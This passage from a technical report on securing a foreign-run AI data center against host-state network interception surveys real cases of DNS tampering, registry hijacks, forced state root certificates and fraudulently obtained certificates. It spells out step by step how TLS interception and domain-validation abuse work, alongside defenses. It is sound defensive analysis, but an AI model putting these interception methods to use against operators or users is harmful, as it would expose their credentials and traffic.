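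Outside researchers would also have trouble noticing the tampering. *Day in the Life of RIPE Atlas* (2025) shows that a worldwide set of volunteer-hosted probes can detect injection from its routine measurements, by checking whether the addresses returned belong to the expected networks. But this covers popular domains, which would not include a gateway used by a few dozen administrators. The operator could compare the DNS answers it gets through its two carriers. *Mind the IP Gap* (2025) distinguishes central DNS censorship, as in China, from systems in which each provider implements the blocking itself, often inconsistently. Different answers would be a useful warning, though matching answers would prove little if one agency ran the equipment at both carriers.

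Equipment that injects forged DNS replies can also expose traffic to outsiders. Until March 2024, a programming error caused some of China's devices to include up to 125 bytes of their own memory in a forged reply. Fan and colleagues used the error to recover pieces of passing network traffic, some of it unrelated to DNS.

### Resolvers that lie

In March 2014 the Turkish government blocked Twitter and then YouTube. Internet providers first changed the answers given by their own DNS resolvers. Bortzmeyer, an engineer at the French domain registry, calls this method very common, and France and Ireland have used it too. It requires only an order and a changed configuration file. Turkish users got around the block by switching to Google's public resolver, and people wrote its address, 8.8.8.8, on city walls.

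On 29 March the providers went further and injected routes for 8.8.8.8/32 into their own networks. Toonk explained in a post quoted by the Internet Society that Turk Telekom set up its own servers at the diverted addresses and answered queries as if it were Google. Those servers returned a Turk Telekom address for twitter.com and youtube.com. Google (2014) confirmed that most Turkish providers were intercepting its DNS service.

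Aben (2014) tracked the episode with measurement probes inside Turkey. The false answers for Twitter stopped on 3 April, the day Turkey lifted the ban, but the false server stayed in place and could have resumed them at any time. Delays to 8.8.8.8 had dropped because the false server was closer than Google's, and they returned to normal on the evening of 7 April. The false answers therefore lasted about five days and the diversion about nine.

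Choosing a foreign resolver by its address did not protect users, because the carriers decided which machine received packets sent to that address. Ordinary DNS gave users no way to check which machine was replying.

### Changing the official record

Each domain suffix has a *registry*, which keeps the master list of names under that suffix and the name servers responsible for each. Customers usually deal with a *registrar*, a company that sells names and passes changes to the registry. Someone who can change a domain's name servers in the registry controls every later DNS answer for that domain worldwide, without touching the victim's network or its carriers.

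From about January 2017 to early 2019, the Sea Turtle attackers broke into registrars, registries and other DNS companies and pointed their victims' domains to name servers the attackers controlled. These servers sent users to imitation login pages that collected their passwords. Each diversion lasted from minutes to days. Cisco's research group Talos, which disclosed the campaign in April 2019, counted at least 40 victim organisations in 13 countries, mostly in the Middle East and North Africa, including foreign ministries and energy companies. Talos judged that a state was behind the campaign but did not say which one.

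Those attackers had to break in because they did not control the registries. A government with jurisdiction over a registry can use a court order instead. In February 2012 American prosecutors seized the gambling site bodog.com by serving an order on Verisign, the American operator of .com. The domain had been registered through a Canadian company, which made no difference. The seizure was public and replaced the site with a notice, but a secret order to intercept traffic would use the same mechanism.

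Deceiving a registry's staff can be as effective as giving them orders. In April 2026 the cryptocurrency service CoW Swap lost control of its domain for several hours after a fraudster deceived the Finnish registry, and users lost an estimated $1.2 million, according to index.vn's *EasyDNS confirms security failure that enabled social engineering attack on eth.limo domain*.

### What DNSSEC proves

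DNSSEC adds digital signatures to DNS records. A valid signature proves that a record came from the holder of the domain's key and that nobody has altered it since. DNSSEC doesn't hide the query, and it can't stop a carrier from dropping the reply.

The difficult part is knowing which key belongs to the domain. DNSSEC solves this by having each level of the name vouch for the one below. If the operator's key for facility.example is *K*, the registry above it publishes a fingerprint, *H*(facility.example, *K*), in what is called a DS record, and signs that record with its own key. *H* is a hash function, which makes it impractical to find a second key with the same fingerprint. To check the address of admin.facility.example, a resolver goes through these steps:

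1. It starts with the root's public key, which came with its software, and uses it to check the signed fingerprint of the key for "example".
2. It fetches the key for "example", computes the fingerprint and compares the two. It then uses this key to check the signed fingerprint of *K*.
3. It fetches *K*, compares fingerprints again, and uses *K* to check the signature on the record that gives the address 203.0.113.10.

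Stripping out the signatures helps an attacker little, because if a domain has no DNSSEC, the level above has to confirm this with a signed statement. Without that statement, a missing signature counts as a failure. Educated Guesswork's *DNS Security, Part II* describes the three possible results: secure, when the whole chain checks out; bogus, when signatures should be there but fail; and insecure, when the domain never had any. A resolver has to reject bogus answers but will accept insecure ones.

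Most devices rely on their resolver to validate DNS answers and accept whatever it reports. If the carrier runs the resolver, it can skip the check or lie about the result, so the facility needs its own validating resolver inside the building.

DNSSEC also depends on other companies signing their domains. Educated Guesswork estimates that in early 2022 almost all domain suffixes were signed, but fewer than 5 percent of registered domains were. The operator can sign its own domains in an afternoon, but if its software supplier hasn't signed, the facility's resolver will classify a forged address for the supplier as "insecure" (unsigned) and accept it.

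#### When the registry belongs to the attacker

For facility.xx, the state's own registry signs the fingerprint of the operator's key, *K*. On the government's order, it can replace that fingerprint with the fingerprint of a key the state generated. Every check then succeeds because the signatures are genuine and the chain is complete. The registry can also delete the fingerprint and sign a statement that the domain has no DNSSEC, so that resolvers accept unsigned forgeries.

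*Mitigating the Hetzner/Linode XMPP.ru MitM interception incident*, an essay about an attack on a Russian chat service, acknowledges this risk but suggests that such a change could be "noisy", since old records stay in caches and a regular probe might notice the new key. That seems right if the registry changes its public records, but a more careful state could leave them alone. DNSSEC signatures are valid however the data arrives, so the registry could sign a false fingerprint in private and have a carrier insert it only into replies bound for the facility, and a probe in California would see nothing wrong. The essay also points out that no public log records changes to DNSSEC keys, so the operator couldn't check one for a false key.

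The operator can protect its own machines by installing *K* directly in their resolvers, which then no longer need the registry to vouch for it. This would not protect the operator's customers, because they use other resolvers.

The state has no such power over a domain registered under a foreign suffix. It would have to compromise the foreign registry or registrar, or deceive their staff, as any outsider would. The essay recommends keeping the signing key away from the company that hosts the DNS records, so that company can't produce valid signatures even if the state orders it to.

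### The eth.limo hijack

An outsider attack of this kind on eth.limo showed both how much DNSSEC can do and how narrow its protection is. Eth.limo is a gateway that lets ordinary browsers open sites with names ending in .eth, which belong to a separate naming system built on the Ethereum blockchain. On 17 April 2026, someone impersonated a member of the eth.limo team and persuaded its registrar, EasyDNS, to hand over the account.

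According to eth.limo's timeline (2026), the attacker changed the domain's name servers at 2:23 the next morning, US Eastern time, and switched them again an hour and a half later. EasyDNS restored the originals at 7:49. For almost five and a half hours, the official record had pointed to servers the attacker controlled.

But the parent zone's records still identified eth.limo's real key, which the attacker did not have. Resolvers that checked DNSSEC therefore rejected the new answers and returned an error. The team knows of no harm to users and believes the attacker obtained no valid certificate, partly because certificate authorities have had to check DNSSEC since March 2026. The gateway was down for those hours, and DNSSEC did not protect users whose resolvers didn't check it from the false answers.

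The hijacker could also have changed the DS record, "but he forgot", as Bortzmeyer (2026) remarks in *Hijacking of eth.limo*. According to Coin-Turk's *Eth.limo’nun kontrolü sosyal mühendislik saldırısıyla ele geçirildi, DNSSEC kurtardı*, someone removed DNSSEC from the domains of two cryptocurrency exchanges, Aerodrome and Velodrome, during hijacks the previous November, and users lost money. A host state that commands the registry can be expected to avoid the eth.limo hijacker's mistake, so the case is good evidence that DNSSEC protects against forged answers but weak evidence that it protects against a hostile registry.

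### Encrypted DNS

DNS over TLS (DoT) and DNS over HTTPS (DoH) encrypt the connection between a client and its resolver. The client also checks the resolver's certificate, which clients in Turkey could not do in 2014. An impostor server at 8.8.8.8 would have had no valid certificate for Google's resolver, so a client that required encryption would have rejected the connection.

Encrypted DNS protects queries only as far as the resolver. The resolver's own queries to name servers usually travel unencrypted, which is how false Chinese records got into Google's cache. A resolver can also return false answers over an encrypted connection, so the facility gains nothing by using DoH to reach its carrier's resolver. DNSSEC complements encrypted DNS because it protects the record itself.

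A state that controls the carriers can block encrypted DNS without much difficulty. DoT has its own port, 853, and a carrier can drop everything sent to it. DoH uses the same port as ordinary web traffic, so the carrier has to recognise the resolver by its address or by the server name that TLS normally reveals at the start of a connection. Fan and colleagues list filters of both kinds among the Great Firewall's other systems. Well-known public resolvers are easy to block with these filters, but an unlisted resolver at the operator's American site would be harder to find.

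Some clients fall back to ordinary DNS when an encrypted connection fails. The state can force this fallback by dropping the encrypted packets, then read the queries and forge the answers. A strictly configured client does not fall back and gets no answer, which is safer for a server that holds model weights.

### Choices for the example facility

The operator has to decide which names to use, which resolver to query, and whether to look up addresses at all. The table shows how well the main arrangements for machines inside the building resist tampering. It assumes the operator has signed both of its domains but has not installed its own key in the resolvers.

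| How a machine finds the address | admin.facility.example, registered in the United States | facility.xx, registered in the host state |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DNS through the carrier's resolver | The carrier can return any address | The carrier can return any address |
| DoH to a foreign resolver that checks DNSSEC | The state can only block the lookup | The registry can order a false answer |
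| Validating resolver inside the facility | The state can only block the lookup | The registry can order a false answer |
| Fixed address in the machine's settings | No lookup to falsify | No lookup to falsify |

The operator should use its American domain name for anything sensitive and keep the local one, facility.xx, only for customers. It may not need a local name at all, though customers may well expect one and a government might require it. The name servers for facility.xx can be abroad, which keeps some foreign lookups off the state's networks, but the .xx registry decides which name servers the world uses for that domain.

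Connecting to a fixed address avoids both the resolver and the registry. This is practical for a few permanent connections, such as the one to the training site, but inconvenient for suppliers that change addresses without notice. It also doesn't protect against rerouting. Turkish users who entered 8.8.8.8 were using a fixed address, but their carriers sent the packets to a different machine.

### What a false answer is worth

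Suppose the state succeeds, and the Californian engineer's computer receives the address of a government machine instead of 203.0.113.10. Her computer connects and asks for admin.facility.example. The government machine has neither the operator's private key nor a certificate for that name that her computer would accept, so the connection fails before she types a password. The state has learned that someone at her IP address tried to reach the gateway, and has temporarily kept her out.

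Educated Guesswork uses this point to explain why browser makers have been slow to check DNSSEC, and adds that an attacker who can forge DNS replies can often redirect the traffic itself. This is true of the host state on its own lines, but a false answer is still convenient there because it sends the whole connection to a server the state chooses, without the carrier having to alter packets in transit. Changing the record at a registry also lets the state redirect traffic that never enters the country, which it can't do from its own lines.

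In recent years, false DNS answers have done the most documented damage through software updates. In August 2024 the security company Volexity reported that a Chinese group it calls StormBamboo had compromised an internet provider in 2023 and altered DNS answers for the update servers of several programs. The programs fetched updates over unencrypted connections without properly checking their signatures, so they installed the group's malware. The false answers stopped when the provider restarted and disconnected parts of its network. In November 2025 the security company ESET reported that another China-aligned group, PlushDaemon, had infected routers and used them to send DNS queries to a server that gave false addresses for update sites.

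Both groups had to break into equipment that a host state could command. But the attacks worked only because the update programs accepted files from whatever machine answered. An updater that checked the supplier's signature would have rejected the files, although a state could still send it an old, correctly signed version with known flaws.

A false DNS answer can also send a facility's servers to the state's own clock if they synchronise time using NTP without authentication. The first login to a new machine over SSH, a common protocol for remote administration, is vulnerable too, because administrators often accept whatever key the machine presents the first time. Internal tools are also vulnerable if engineers have turned off certificate checking to get past an error.

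Data center plans usually give email too little attention. Mail servers look up the recipient's domain to find out where to deliver mail, and many will deliver it even if they can't authenticate the receiving server. If the registry changes the record for facility.xx, mail sent to that domain from anywhere in the world can go to the state, including password-reset links for accounts at foreign companies. The operator can keep those links from the state by never using an address under the local suffix for account recovery.

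A certificate authority also relies on DNS to check whether an applicant controls a domain. An attacker who gives the authority a false DNS answer may therefore obtain a genuine certificate, and the engineer's connection would then no longer fail.

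## State root certificates forced onto devices

A state can successfully impersonate the gateway by getting its own root certificate into the trust store of the engineer's computer. Kazakhstan openly tried this on its whole population, and a Russian group did it covertly to foreign embassies in Moscow.

### How one root opens every connection

Anyone can make a root certificate in a few minutes with free software. It contains a name, a public key and a signature made with the matching private key, so no outside party vouches for it. Once a root certificate is in a device's trust store, the device accepts any certificate that the holder of the private key signs.

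Suppose a server in the example facility has the state's root in its trust store and connects to updates.supplier.example. A machine on the carrier's line can intercept the connection like this:

1. The server's opening message normally includes the name updates.supplier.example, unencrypted. The machine reads the name and holds the message back.
2. The machine opens its own TLS connection to the real supplier and looks at the supplier's certificate.
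3. It generates a new key pair, writes a certificate that binds updates.supplier.example to the new public key, and signs it. In practice it signs with an intermediate key that the root has certified, so that the root's private key can stay in a safe.
4. The server follows the signatures back to the state's root, finds the name and dates in order, and accepts the certificate. The machine can also sign the handshake, because it made the key.
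5. There are now two encrypted connections, one on each side of the machine. It decrypts everything that arrives on one, reads or changes it, and encrypts it again for the other.

The certificate check was supposed to prevent exactly this, but the added root makes the check succeed, so neither end sees an error.

The added root works for every domain unless the trust store limits it to certain names. Firefox, for example, accepts one Turkish government root only for names under .tr. A state that wants to read connections to foreign sites needs a root without such a limit. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs in which certificate authorities record the certificates they issue, doesn't prevent this interception because browsers don't require log entries for certificates issued under locally added roots. Browsers that pin the keys of certain sites usually exempt locally added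 roots from that check too.

The exception exists because many companies intercept their employees' traffic this way to look for malware, and some antivirus programs do the same on home computers. A browser can't easily tell a company's root certificate from a government's.

### Kazakhstan's first attempt

*Investigating Large Scale HTTPS Interception in Kazakhstan* (Sundara Raman, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest account of a state forcing a root certificate onto devices in its own country. In November 2015 Kazakhstan amended its communications law to require carriers to apply a "national security certificate" to all traffic to or from foreign destinations. Such a rule would cover nearly everything a foreign-operated AI facility sends, since its engineers and head office are abroad.

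Kazakhstan's largest carrier, the state-controlled Kazakhtelecom, announced that it would start requiring a state root certificate on users' devices on 1 January 2016. EFF, an American digital-rights group, reported that the company seemed to have removed the announcement within days. EFF also found plenty of vague language in the law that could justify mass surveillance. Several organisations sued, and the government dropped the plan.

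Around the same time, the government asked Mozilla to include its root in Firefox. This would have served the state far better, because every copy of Firefox in the world would then have accepted its certificates without the user doing anything. Mozilla refused because of incomplete audit reports and concern that the root would be used for interception, according to Sundara Raman and colleagues. A Mozilla spokesperson later said there was evidence that it already had been, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists article *Kazakhstan’s move to control internet prompts censorship, surveillance concerns*. Sundara Raman and colleagues describe no interception before 2019, so it is probably safer to say only that Mozilla was concerned about it.

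### The pilot of summer 2019

On 17 July 2019, Kazakh carriers began telling subscribers to install a government root certificate called Qaznet Trust Network. The mobile company Tele2 texted subscribers that Article 26 of the communications law required them to install it on every device, and that they would otherwise have trouble reaching some sites. Adil Nurmakov, a Kazakh political scientist, told CPJ that individuals were not legally obliged to install it. The law placed the duty on carriers. A commenter on Mozilla's public bug report *MITM on all HTTPS traffic in Kazakhstan* translated the clause as amended in December 2017. It required carriers with international links to pass encrypted traffic using security certificates, except for traffic encrypted inside Kazakhstan with cryptographic tools.

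The government called the interception a pilot. Global Voices reported that the prosecutor general said on 1 August that the certificate protected users from illicit content and cyberattacks and that the state guaranteed their privacy.

#### What set it off

Sundara Raman and colleagues found that the system intercepted a connection only if the connection crossed a particular part of Kazakhtelecom's network, the client's opening message named one of the targeted domains, and the server presented a certificate that browsers already accepted. Even then, the system did not intercept every connection.

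The system intercepted connections into Kazakhstan as well as out of it. The researchers could therefore test it from North America by connecting to an ordinary server in Kazakhstan, even one unrelated to Facebook, asking for facebook.com, and checking whether a forged certificate came back. The system copied the names in the forged certificate from the server's real one, so a request for facebook.com sent to a bank's server appeared to return a Qaznet certificate in the bank's name.

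The same equipment could intercept an engineer's login to the example facility from California as easily as an outgoing connection from one of the facility's servers. The state would only have to add admin.facility.example to the list of names. The third condition would have exempted a server whose certificate came from a private authority, but whoever built this system chose to include that condition, and another builder could leave it out.

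#### How far it reached

More than 200,000 machines in Kazakhstan answered TLS connections, and 6,736 of them, in 85 networks, had certificates that browsers accepted. On 22 July the researchers connected to all 6,736. They received forged certificates for 459 (about 7 percent) when connecting from North America and for 1,598 (24 percent) when connecting from a rented server in Kazakhstan, because more of the paths from that server crossed the intercepting equipment.

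Researchers located the interception equipment by sending packets that expire after a set number of network hops and noting the smallest number that still produced a forged certificate. In 95 percent of cases, the forgery came from between the same few routers, all in Kazakhtelecom's main network. Some of the 459 servers belonged to banks and a mobile company, but their traffic also crossed that network. Customers of another carrier were therefore exposed wherever that carrier bought its onward connection from Kazakhtelecom.

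These percentages apply to servers on the tested paths. Nobody has published how many people's traffic the state intercepted, and none of the websites the researchers asked could share data.

Of the 10,000 most popular domains, 37 triggered interception. Twenty belonged to Google, seven to Facebook and seven to the Russian company Mail.ru; the other three included Twitter. Most were for social media and communication, including Gmail and Facebook's Messenger. Sundara Raman and colleagues conclude that the motive was surveillance. A commenter on the bug report likewise argued that filtering illegal web pages gives no reason to intercept email. But some users who had installed the root reported that individual Facebook pages were blocked, which a carrier can't do without decrypting the connection, so the system may have been used for both surveillance and blocking. The researchers' tests found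 no changes to page contents.

#### A system still under construction

The operators switched the system off from 26 to 30 July and changed how it set certificate dates. Until 19 July it had used 1,024-bit keys, which, according to the study, many states could probably break. Other governments may therefore also have been able to read the traffic of users who accepted the Kazakh root in those first days. The carriers also handed out the root from an unencrypted page, and another commenter pointed out that anyone who could impersonate that page could have distributed their own root.

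Server operators could detect the machine because, when it connected to the real website, its opening message listed encryption options in a combination that almost no ordinary software sends. A website that recognised this pattern could warn the user or withhold sensitive data. This check is useful for a gateway whose few dozen users all run known software, though a better-built machine could imitate that software.

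#### Users who did not install it

The system intercepted connections whether or not the user had installed the root. Browsers without the root rejected the certificate they received. Syria had intercepted Facebook in 2011 and China had intercepted GitHub in 2013 with certificates that browsers also rejected, but users could dismiss the warning. By 2019 most of the targeted sites used strict transport security, which tells browsers to allow no exceptions, so the page didn't open at all. Installing the root was officially voluntary, but users who didn't install it and accept the interception lost access to Gmail.

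Kazakhstan ended the pilot on 7 August and said that it would use the system again "when there is a threat".

### Why browsers blocked the root

On 21 August 2019 Mozilla and Google shipped changes that made Firefox and Chrome reject the Qaznet root even if the user had installed it. Browsers normally accept roots that a device's owner adds. Mozilla and Google justified the exception on the grounds that the owners had not made a free or informed choice. The carriers had presented the certificate as a safety measure, and the browser still showed the padlock while the state read the page.

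Some commenters on the bug report also objected, one fearing that Kazakhstan would ban Firefox and another that the government would force people to use its own browser. Others asked Mozilla not to block every Kazakh certificate authority, because the tax office and other official sites depended on some of them. Mozilla avoided that problem by blocking only the specific root, but the state could still create a new root.

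The block also works only in the browsers that apply it. A program on a Linux server that checks certificates against the system's trust store doesn't use Firefox's list of blocked roots. Almost all the software in an AI facility is of this kind, so Mozilla's and Google's blocks protect it very little.

### From 2020 to the present

In December 2020 the government sent out text messages again, this time with a new root called Information Security Certification Authority, as part of a cybersecurity exercise in the capital. Sundara Raman wrote for APNIC (2021) that his team detected interception only on 6 December, of the same domains as before and on a slightly larger scale. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla blocked the new root later that month.

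This time an official, Ramil Bektemirov of the State Technical Service, the state company that runs the system, confirmed that it used interception. He said that makers of network protection equipment did the same, that about 70 percent of traffic was encrypted, and that prohibited content in it could not be found any other way. He is right if the aim is to block single pages, but the same argument would equally support reading all encrypted traffic.

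*Kazakhstan*, a study by OONI, which measures censorship using volunteers' devices, found that interception continued. Between 2021 and 2024, forged certificates appeared on at least 19 networks for at least 14 domains. Most of the domains were news sites, many of them Russian, but one was Pinterest. The root certificates all became valid on 28 February 2020, less than three hours apart. OONI suspects that the state made them in advance so that it could switch to another when browsers blocked one.

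The state ran this system carelessly. Each intermediate certificate lasted 75 days, and between November 2021 and August 2023 none was valid, so even a user who had installed the root certificate as instructed would have seen an error. OONI cannot explain this gap. By then the state may have been using the equipment mainly to block sites, for which an expired certificate works as well as a valid one.

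The legal basis still exists, at least in outline. An English translation of Kazakhstan's *On Communications* (2004), including amendments in force from January 2026, defines a security certificate as something "used to route traffic containing protocols that support encryption". A body chosen by the National Security Committee, the country's main security service, issues these certificates. According to zakonpravo.kz's *Article 9-2. State monopoly in the field of information security*, the State Technical Service also has a legal monopoly on organising the exchange points where carriers swap internet traffic. The state is therefore positioned to intercept traffic even between private carriers.

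Kazakhstan is also trying to attract the kind of facility that forced root certificates would affect. TTTU's *Law on the Development of Telecommunications and Digital Infrastructure Adopted in Kazakhstan* (2026) describes a June 2026 law meant to develop data centers and the telecommunications market.

### The embassies in Moscow

The Russian campaign against foreign embassies that Microsoft disclosed in July 2025 is the closest documented parallel to an attack on a foreign-run AI facility. The group Secret Blizzard had been running it from inside local internet providers since at least 2024. International law forbids a host state to enter an embassy without permission, so the network is one of the few ways it can get in.

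Microsoft reports that the false login page led victims to a program posing as an installer for Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus product. The disguise was plausible because genuine antivirus software may well request permission to install a root certificate. The program requested administrator rights and added two certificates to the Windows trust store. Firefox keeps a separate store, so the program also changed a setting to make Firefox accept the root certificates in the Windows store.

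Besides adding root certificates, the malware loosened the computer's firewall, switched on file sharing and created an administrator account with a password that never expired. If the embassy had found and deleted only the certificates, the attackers would still have had access to the machine. Microsoft did not see them move to other computers, and it could not recover a second program that the malware fetched.

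The Moscow roots were harder to counter than the Kazakh ones because they were secret. Kazakhstan had to publish its root for millions of people to install it, and researchers had a copy within days. Browser makers cannot block a root they have never seen, and the Moscow roots went to a handful of computers.

Microsoft doesn't report seeing any decrypted traffic, so its judgement of how much the attackers could read is based on its analysis of the program and the redirection. In 2023, the security company ESET described a nearly identical campaign in Belarus, in which attackers used local providers and fake login pages to compromise at least four embassies. Sherrod DeGrippo of Microsoft warns in The Record's news article *Microsoft* that other states with influence over their carriers, such as China, Iran and North Korea, may copy the technique. Microsoft advises organisations in Moscow to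 send all their traffic through an encrypted tunnel to a network they trust.

### Russia's national certificate authority

Russia also has a state root, created for a different reason. After the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, sanctions led foreign certificate authorities to stop serving many Russian customers, and banks and government sites couldn't renew their certificates. In March the digital ministry set up a national authority and offered free certificates to Russian organisations. Sberbank, the largest bank, began moving its sites to them later that year.

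Sanctions had created a real need for the state root certificate. But Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge did not include it, so customers had to install it themselves or use a Russian browser that included it, such as Yandex's. EFF warned that a root people install to reach their bank can also be used to impersonate Gmail. Yandex partly addressed this risk by having its browser accept the national certificates only for sites on a published list, but Windows applies no such limit to a root that a user installs.

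No interception using this root seems to be publicly documented, but the case shows that a state can get its root onto a great many devices without threats or tricks. People will install it without much thought if it lets them access their bank account.

### The European Union's rules

The EU went through the browsers, as Kazakhstan tried and failed to do in 2015. Its 2024 revision of eIDAS, a regulation on electronic identity, requires browsers to recognise qualified website certificates, which state the legal identity of the organisation behind a site. Companies issue these certificates, and each member state supervises the issuers on its territory and decides which ones are on its approved list.

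The European Commission's stated purpose is to let people see who runs a website, which an ordinary certificate usually does not show. Critics worried more about who would control the roots. In late 2023, more than 500 researchers signed an open letter against the near-final text, and Mozilla and other companies also objected. They argued that any member state could approve an authority that then issued certificates for interception, that these certificates would work against users in all the other member states, and that browsers could not remove the authority without government consent.

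The final law answers part of this objection. A recital, which explains a law but doesn't bind like an article, leaves browser makers free to choose how to authenticate domains and encrypt traffic. An article lets them take precautions against particular certificates if they have substantiated concerns about a security breach and notify the authorities. If browsers may use the qualified certificate only to display a name, and still require an ordinary certificate for encryption, a corrupt authority could mislabel a site but not intercept its traffic. The critics' scenario becomes possible if regulators or courts read the duty more broadly.

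The comparison with Kazakhstan is unfair to the EU in most respects, because the EU's rules provide for supervision and audits and there is no sign of interception. But a misused European root would be more dangerous than the Kazakh one in one way, since users would not have to install it. If Mozilla accepted the root for encryption, it could also reach servers that have never run a browser, because many Linux systems copy their trust store from Mozilla's list of roots.

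### Which devices at an AI facility would accept such a root

The state's root certificate has to be on the device that opens the connection, because that device checks the other side's certificate. For software updates and uploads, that device is a server in the building, and for administrator logins it is the engineer's laptop.

#### Servers

A state cannot directly add a root certificate to a server through the network alone. It needs administrator rights or a way to alter the software. The operator can make this harder by building the system image in its home country with a fixed trust store and making the image read-only. If the hardware attestation report covers that image, the operator can refuse to send the key for the model weights to any server whose trust store has changed.

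One server may have several trust stores, so an operator who checks only the system's store may miss a root in another. Java has its own store, many Python programs come with another, and software containers include copies of whatever their makers used. Container images and packages from a local supplier need particular care, as does any official software that the host state requires the operator to run.

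#### Staff laptops

If the engineer in California visits the site and goes online through a hotel or a local provider, she faces the same trick as the embassy staff in Moscow. Without administrator rights she could not install a root certificate for the whole machine, but Windows lets ordinary users add one for their own account unless the company blocks this through central management. That management system can also add a root to every laptop at once, so its administrator accounts are a very attractive target.

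Some companies already install their own root certificate on every laptop so that they can inspect traffic. If the operator puts an inspection machine in the host state, that machine holds a key that can sign certificates all of the operator's laptops will accept. Keeping such equipment out of the country would be wiser.

Phones are somewhat better protected. Since 2016, Android apps have by default ignored roots that the user adds, though browsers may still accept them.

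#### Local contractors

Contractors who maintain the power, cooling and network equipment are probably the most vulnerable group. They bring their own laptops, and their employers have to obey the host state. Some will already have a state root installed for ordinary reasons. A technician in Russia, for example, might have one because he banks with Sberbank. If he logs in to the facility's cooling system over the internet, the carrier can read his password without tricking him.

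The operator can't inspect every contractor's private computer, but it can block those computers from connecting. It can lend contractors managed laptops instead, which cost little compared with the equipment they maintain. The operator also needs to check the controllers, because a contractor may have configured them before delivery.

#### Customers

The operator does not control its customers' devices. A ministry or bank in the host state will install the state's root certificate if its government tells it to, and the carrier can then read the customer's prompts and the service's answers. The carrier can also copy the customer's access key and use the service in the customer's name.

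The operator could look for the unusual opening messages that revealed the Kazakh system, and warn the customer or refuse the connection. A customer that installed the root under orders may not be able to do much about the warning. Customers abroad, like the engineer in California, don't have the root, so the state would need a certificate from an authority their computers already trust to impersonate the facility to them.

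## Obtaining a genuine certificate by controlling the network path

A certificate authority (CA) will issue a certificate to anyone who can show control of the domain it names. For most certificates, the proof is a short, unencrypted exchange with the domain's server. The example facility's gateway is in the host state, so this exchange runs over the host state's carriers, and the state can complete it in the operator's place and obtain a genuine certificate for admin.facility.example. Computers everywhere, including the engineer's laptop in California, accept that certificate without anyone having to install a root certificate.

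### How a certificate authority checks a domain

The check is known as domain control validation. Its rules come from the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of CAs and makers of browsers and other software. Suppose the state applies to a CA that uses ACME, the usual protocol for automatic issuance:

1. The state generates a key pair, opens an account with the CA and requests a certificate that binds admin.facility.example to the new public key.
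2. The CA sends back a random token and asks the applicant to put it in a file at a set place on the web server for that name.
3. The CA looks up the name. The operator's American name servers return the true address, 203.0.113.10.
4. The CA connects to that address over unencrypted HTTP and asks for the file. The request enters the host state through one of the two licensed carriers, where a machine on the line intercepts it and returns the file.
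5. The CA finds its token and signs the certificate.

The request never reaches the real gateway, which doesn't need to run a web server because the carrier's machine can answer for it. The CA cannot require an encrypted connection, because a first-time applicant has no certificate yet.

The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* also allow the CA to make a special TLS connection to the server, which the state could answer in the same way, or to look for the token in the domain's DNS records. The DNS check goes to the operator's name servers in the United States, so the host state would have to divert it. But the applicant, in this case the state, normally chooses the method, and it will choose one that crosses its own lines. In *Cryptographically-Secured Domain Validation* (2026), Cimaszewski, Birge-Lee and colleagues analysed a large CA's early-2024 records for about 400 million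 domains and found that 68 percent used the HTTP check and 30.8 percent the DNS check.

Once it has the certificate, the state can run the same kind of interception machine that Kazakhstan did, and the engineer's laptop shows no warning. The state could then read administrator logins and customer requests. It could also read model weights being sent to the facility, if the sending program identifies the facility by an ordinary public certificate.

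The method works most easily for domain names whose servers are in the host state. A software supplier's servers are probably abroad, so a CA's request to them would not pass through the host state's carriers. To get a certificate for updates.supplier.example, the state would have to announce a false route or tamper with the supplier's DNS records.

### The jabber.ru interception

The best-documented case of this attack from inside a provider's network targeted Jabber.ru, also known as xmpp.ru, the largest Russian service for the open chat protocol XMPP. In 2023 it used a dedicated server at Hetzner and two virtual servers at Linode, both hosting companies, and all three servers were in Germany.

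On 16 October 2023 an administrator connected to the service and got a message that its certificate had expired, although all the certificates on the server were current. ValdikSS (2023), in *Encrypted traffic interception on Hetzner and Linode*, reports that the expired certificate was not on the server and belonged to a different private key. It appeared only on port 5222, which chat programs use to log in. Connections to port 5223 arrived unaltered.

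The investigators found no sign of a break-in in the logs, running programs or memory of the operating system's kernel. But every packet carries a counter that each router lowers by one, and connections to port 5222 reached the server with the counter at 64, a common starting value, as if no router had handled them. At Linode, a test from outside took 13 steps to reach port 5222 but 14 to reach the server's remote-login port. An extra machine therefore stood in front of the server, answering connections to port 5222 itself and passing other traffic on.

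Public certificate logs contained six certificates from Let's Encrypt, a free CA, that nobody at jabber.ru had requested. The earliest dated from 18 April 2023 and two more from 18 July, the day the Hetzner server lost its network link for 19 seconds. An outside scanner had recorded one of these certificates on the Linode servers from 21 July, so ValdikSS treats 90 days of interception as confirmed and six months as possible.

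The interception covered every connection to port 5222. Whoever ran it could download a user's contacts and stored messages, or send messages in the user's name, without knowing the password. End-to-end encryption protected only those users who had checked each other's keys. XMPP also supports channel binding, which ties a login to one encrypted connection, so the login fails if an interceptor has split that connection in two. Channel binding would have exposed the interception, but jabber.ru had not enabled it.

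The attackers gave themselves away by carelessly letting their certificate for jabber.ru expire three days after they obtained a new one for xmpp.ru on 13 October. A simple renewal script would have kept the interception going.

ValdikSS believes that this was lawful interception, which the German police had required both companies to set up. ValdikSS considers it much less likely that an intruder broke into both companies' internal networks to reach the same chat service. Lawful interception is a reasonable inference, but it is unconfirmed. The discoverers cite no court order, and neither company had given them an adequate answer by 20 October.

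A host state could copy the method without a hosting company's help. The foreign operator runs its own building, but the state could put the extra machine in a carrier's equipment room at the other end of the fibre.

### The same attack with a false route

An attacker who is not near the server has to redirect the CA's request to itself. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC067v3* (2024) cites two thefts in which attackers did this with BGP hijacks, one from Celer Bridge in August 2022 and one from KLAYswap, another cryptocurrency service. In both, a false route led a CA to issue a certificate to the thieves, and users' browsers then accepted the thieves' imitation of a website as genuine.

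The host state could use this version against names with servers abroad, and keep the certificate after withdrawing the route.

### Checking from several places

The CAs' main defense against hijacks is multi-perspective issuance corroboration (MPIC). The CA makes its usual check from one place, the primary perspective, and repeats it from several remote perspectives. A remote perspective corroborates the result if it receives the same token. The ballot that introduced MPIC was meant to counter false routes exactly as specific as the true one, since these usually divert traffic from only part of the internet.

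Dickson (2023) explained the quorum table in *Multi-Perspective Issuance Corroboration Updates* while the rule was still a draft. The table allows one remote perspective to fail to corroborate when there are two to five, and two when there are six or more. The primary check must always succeed.

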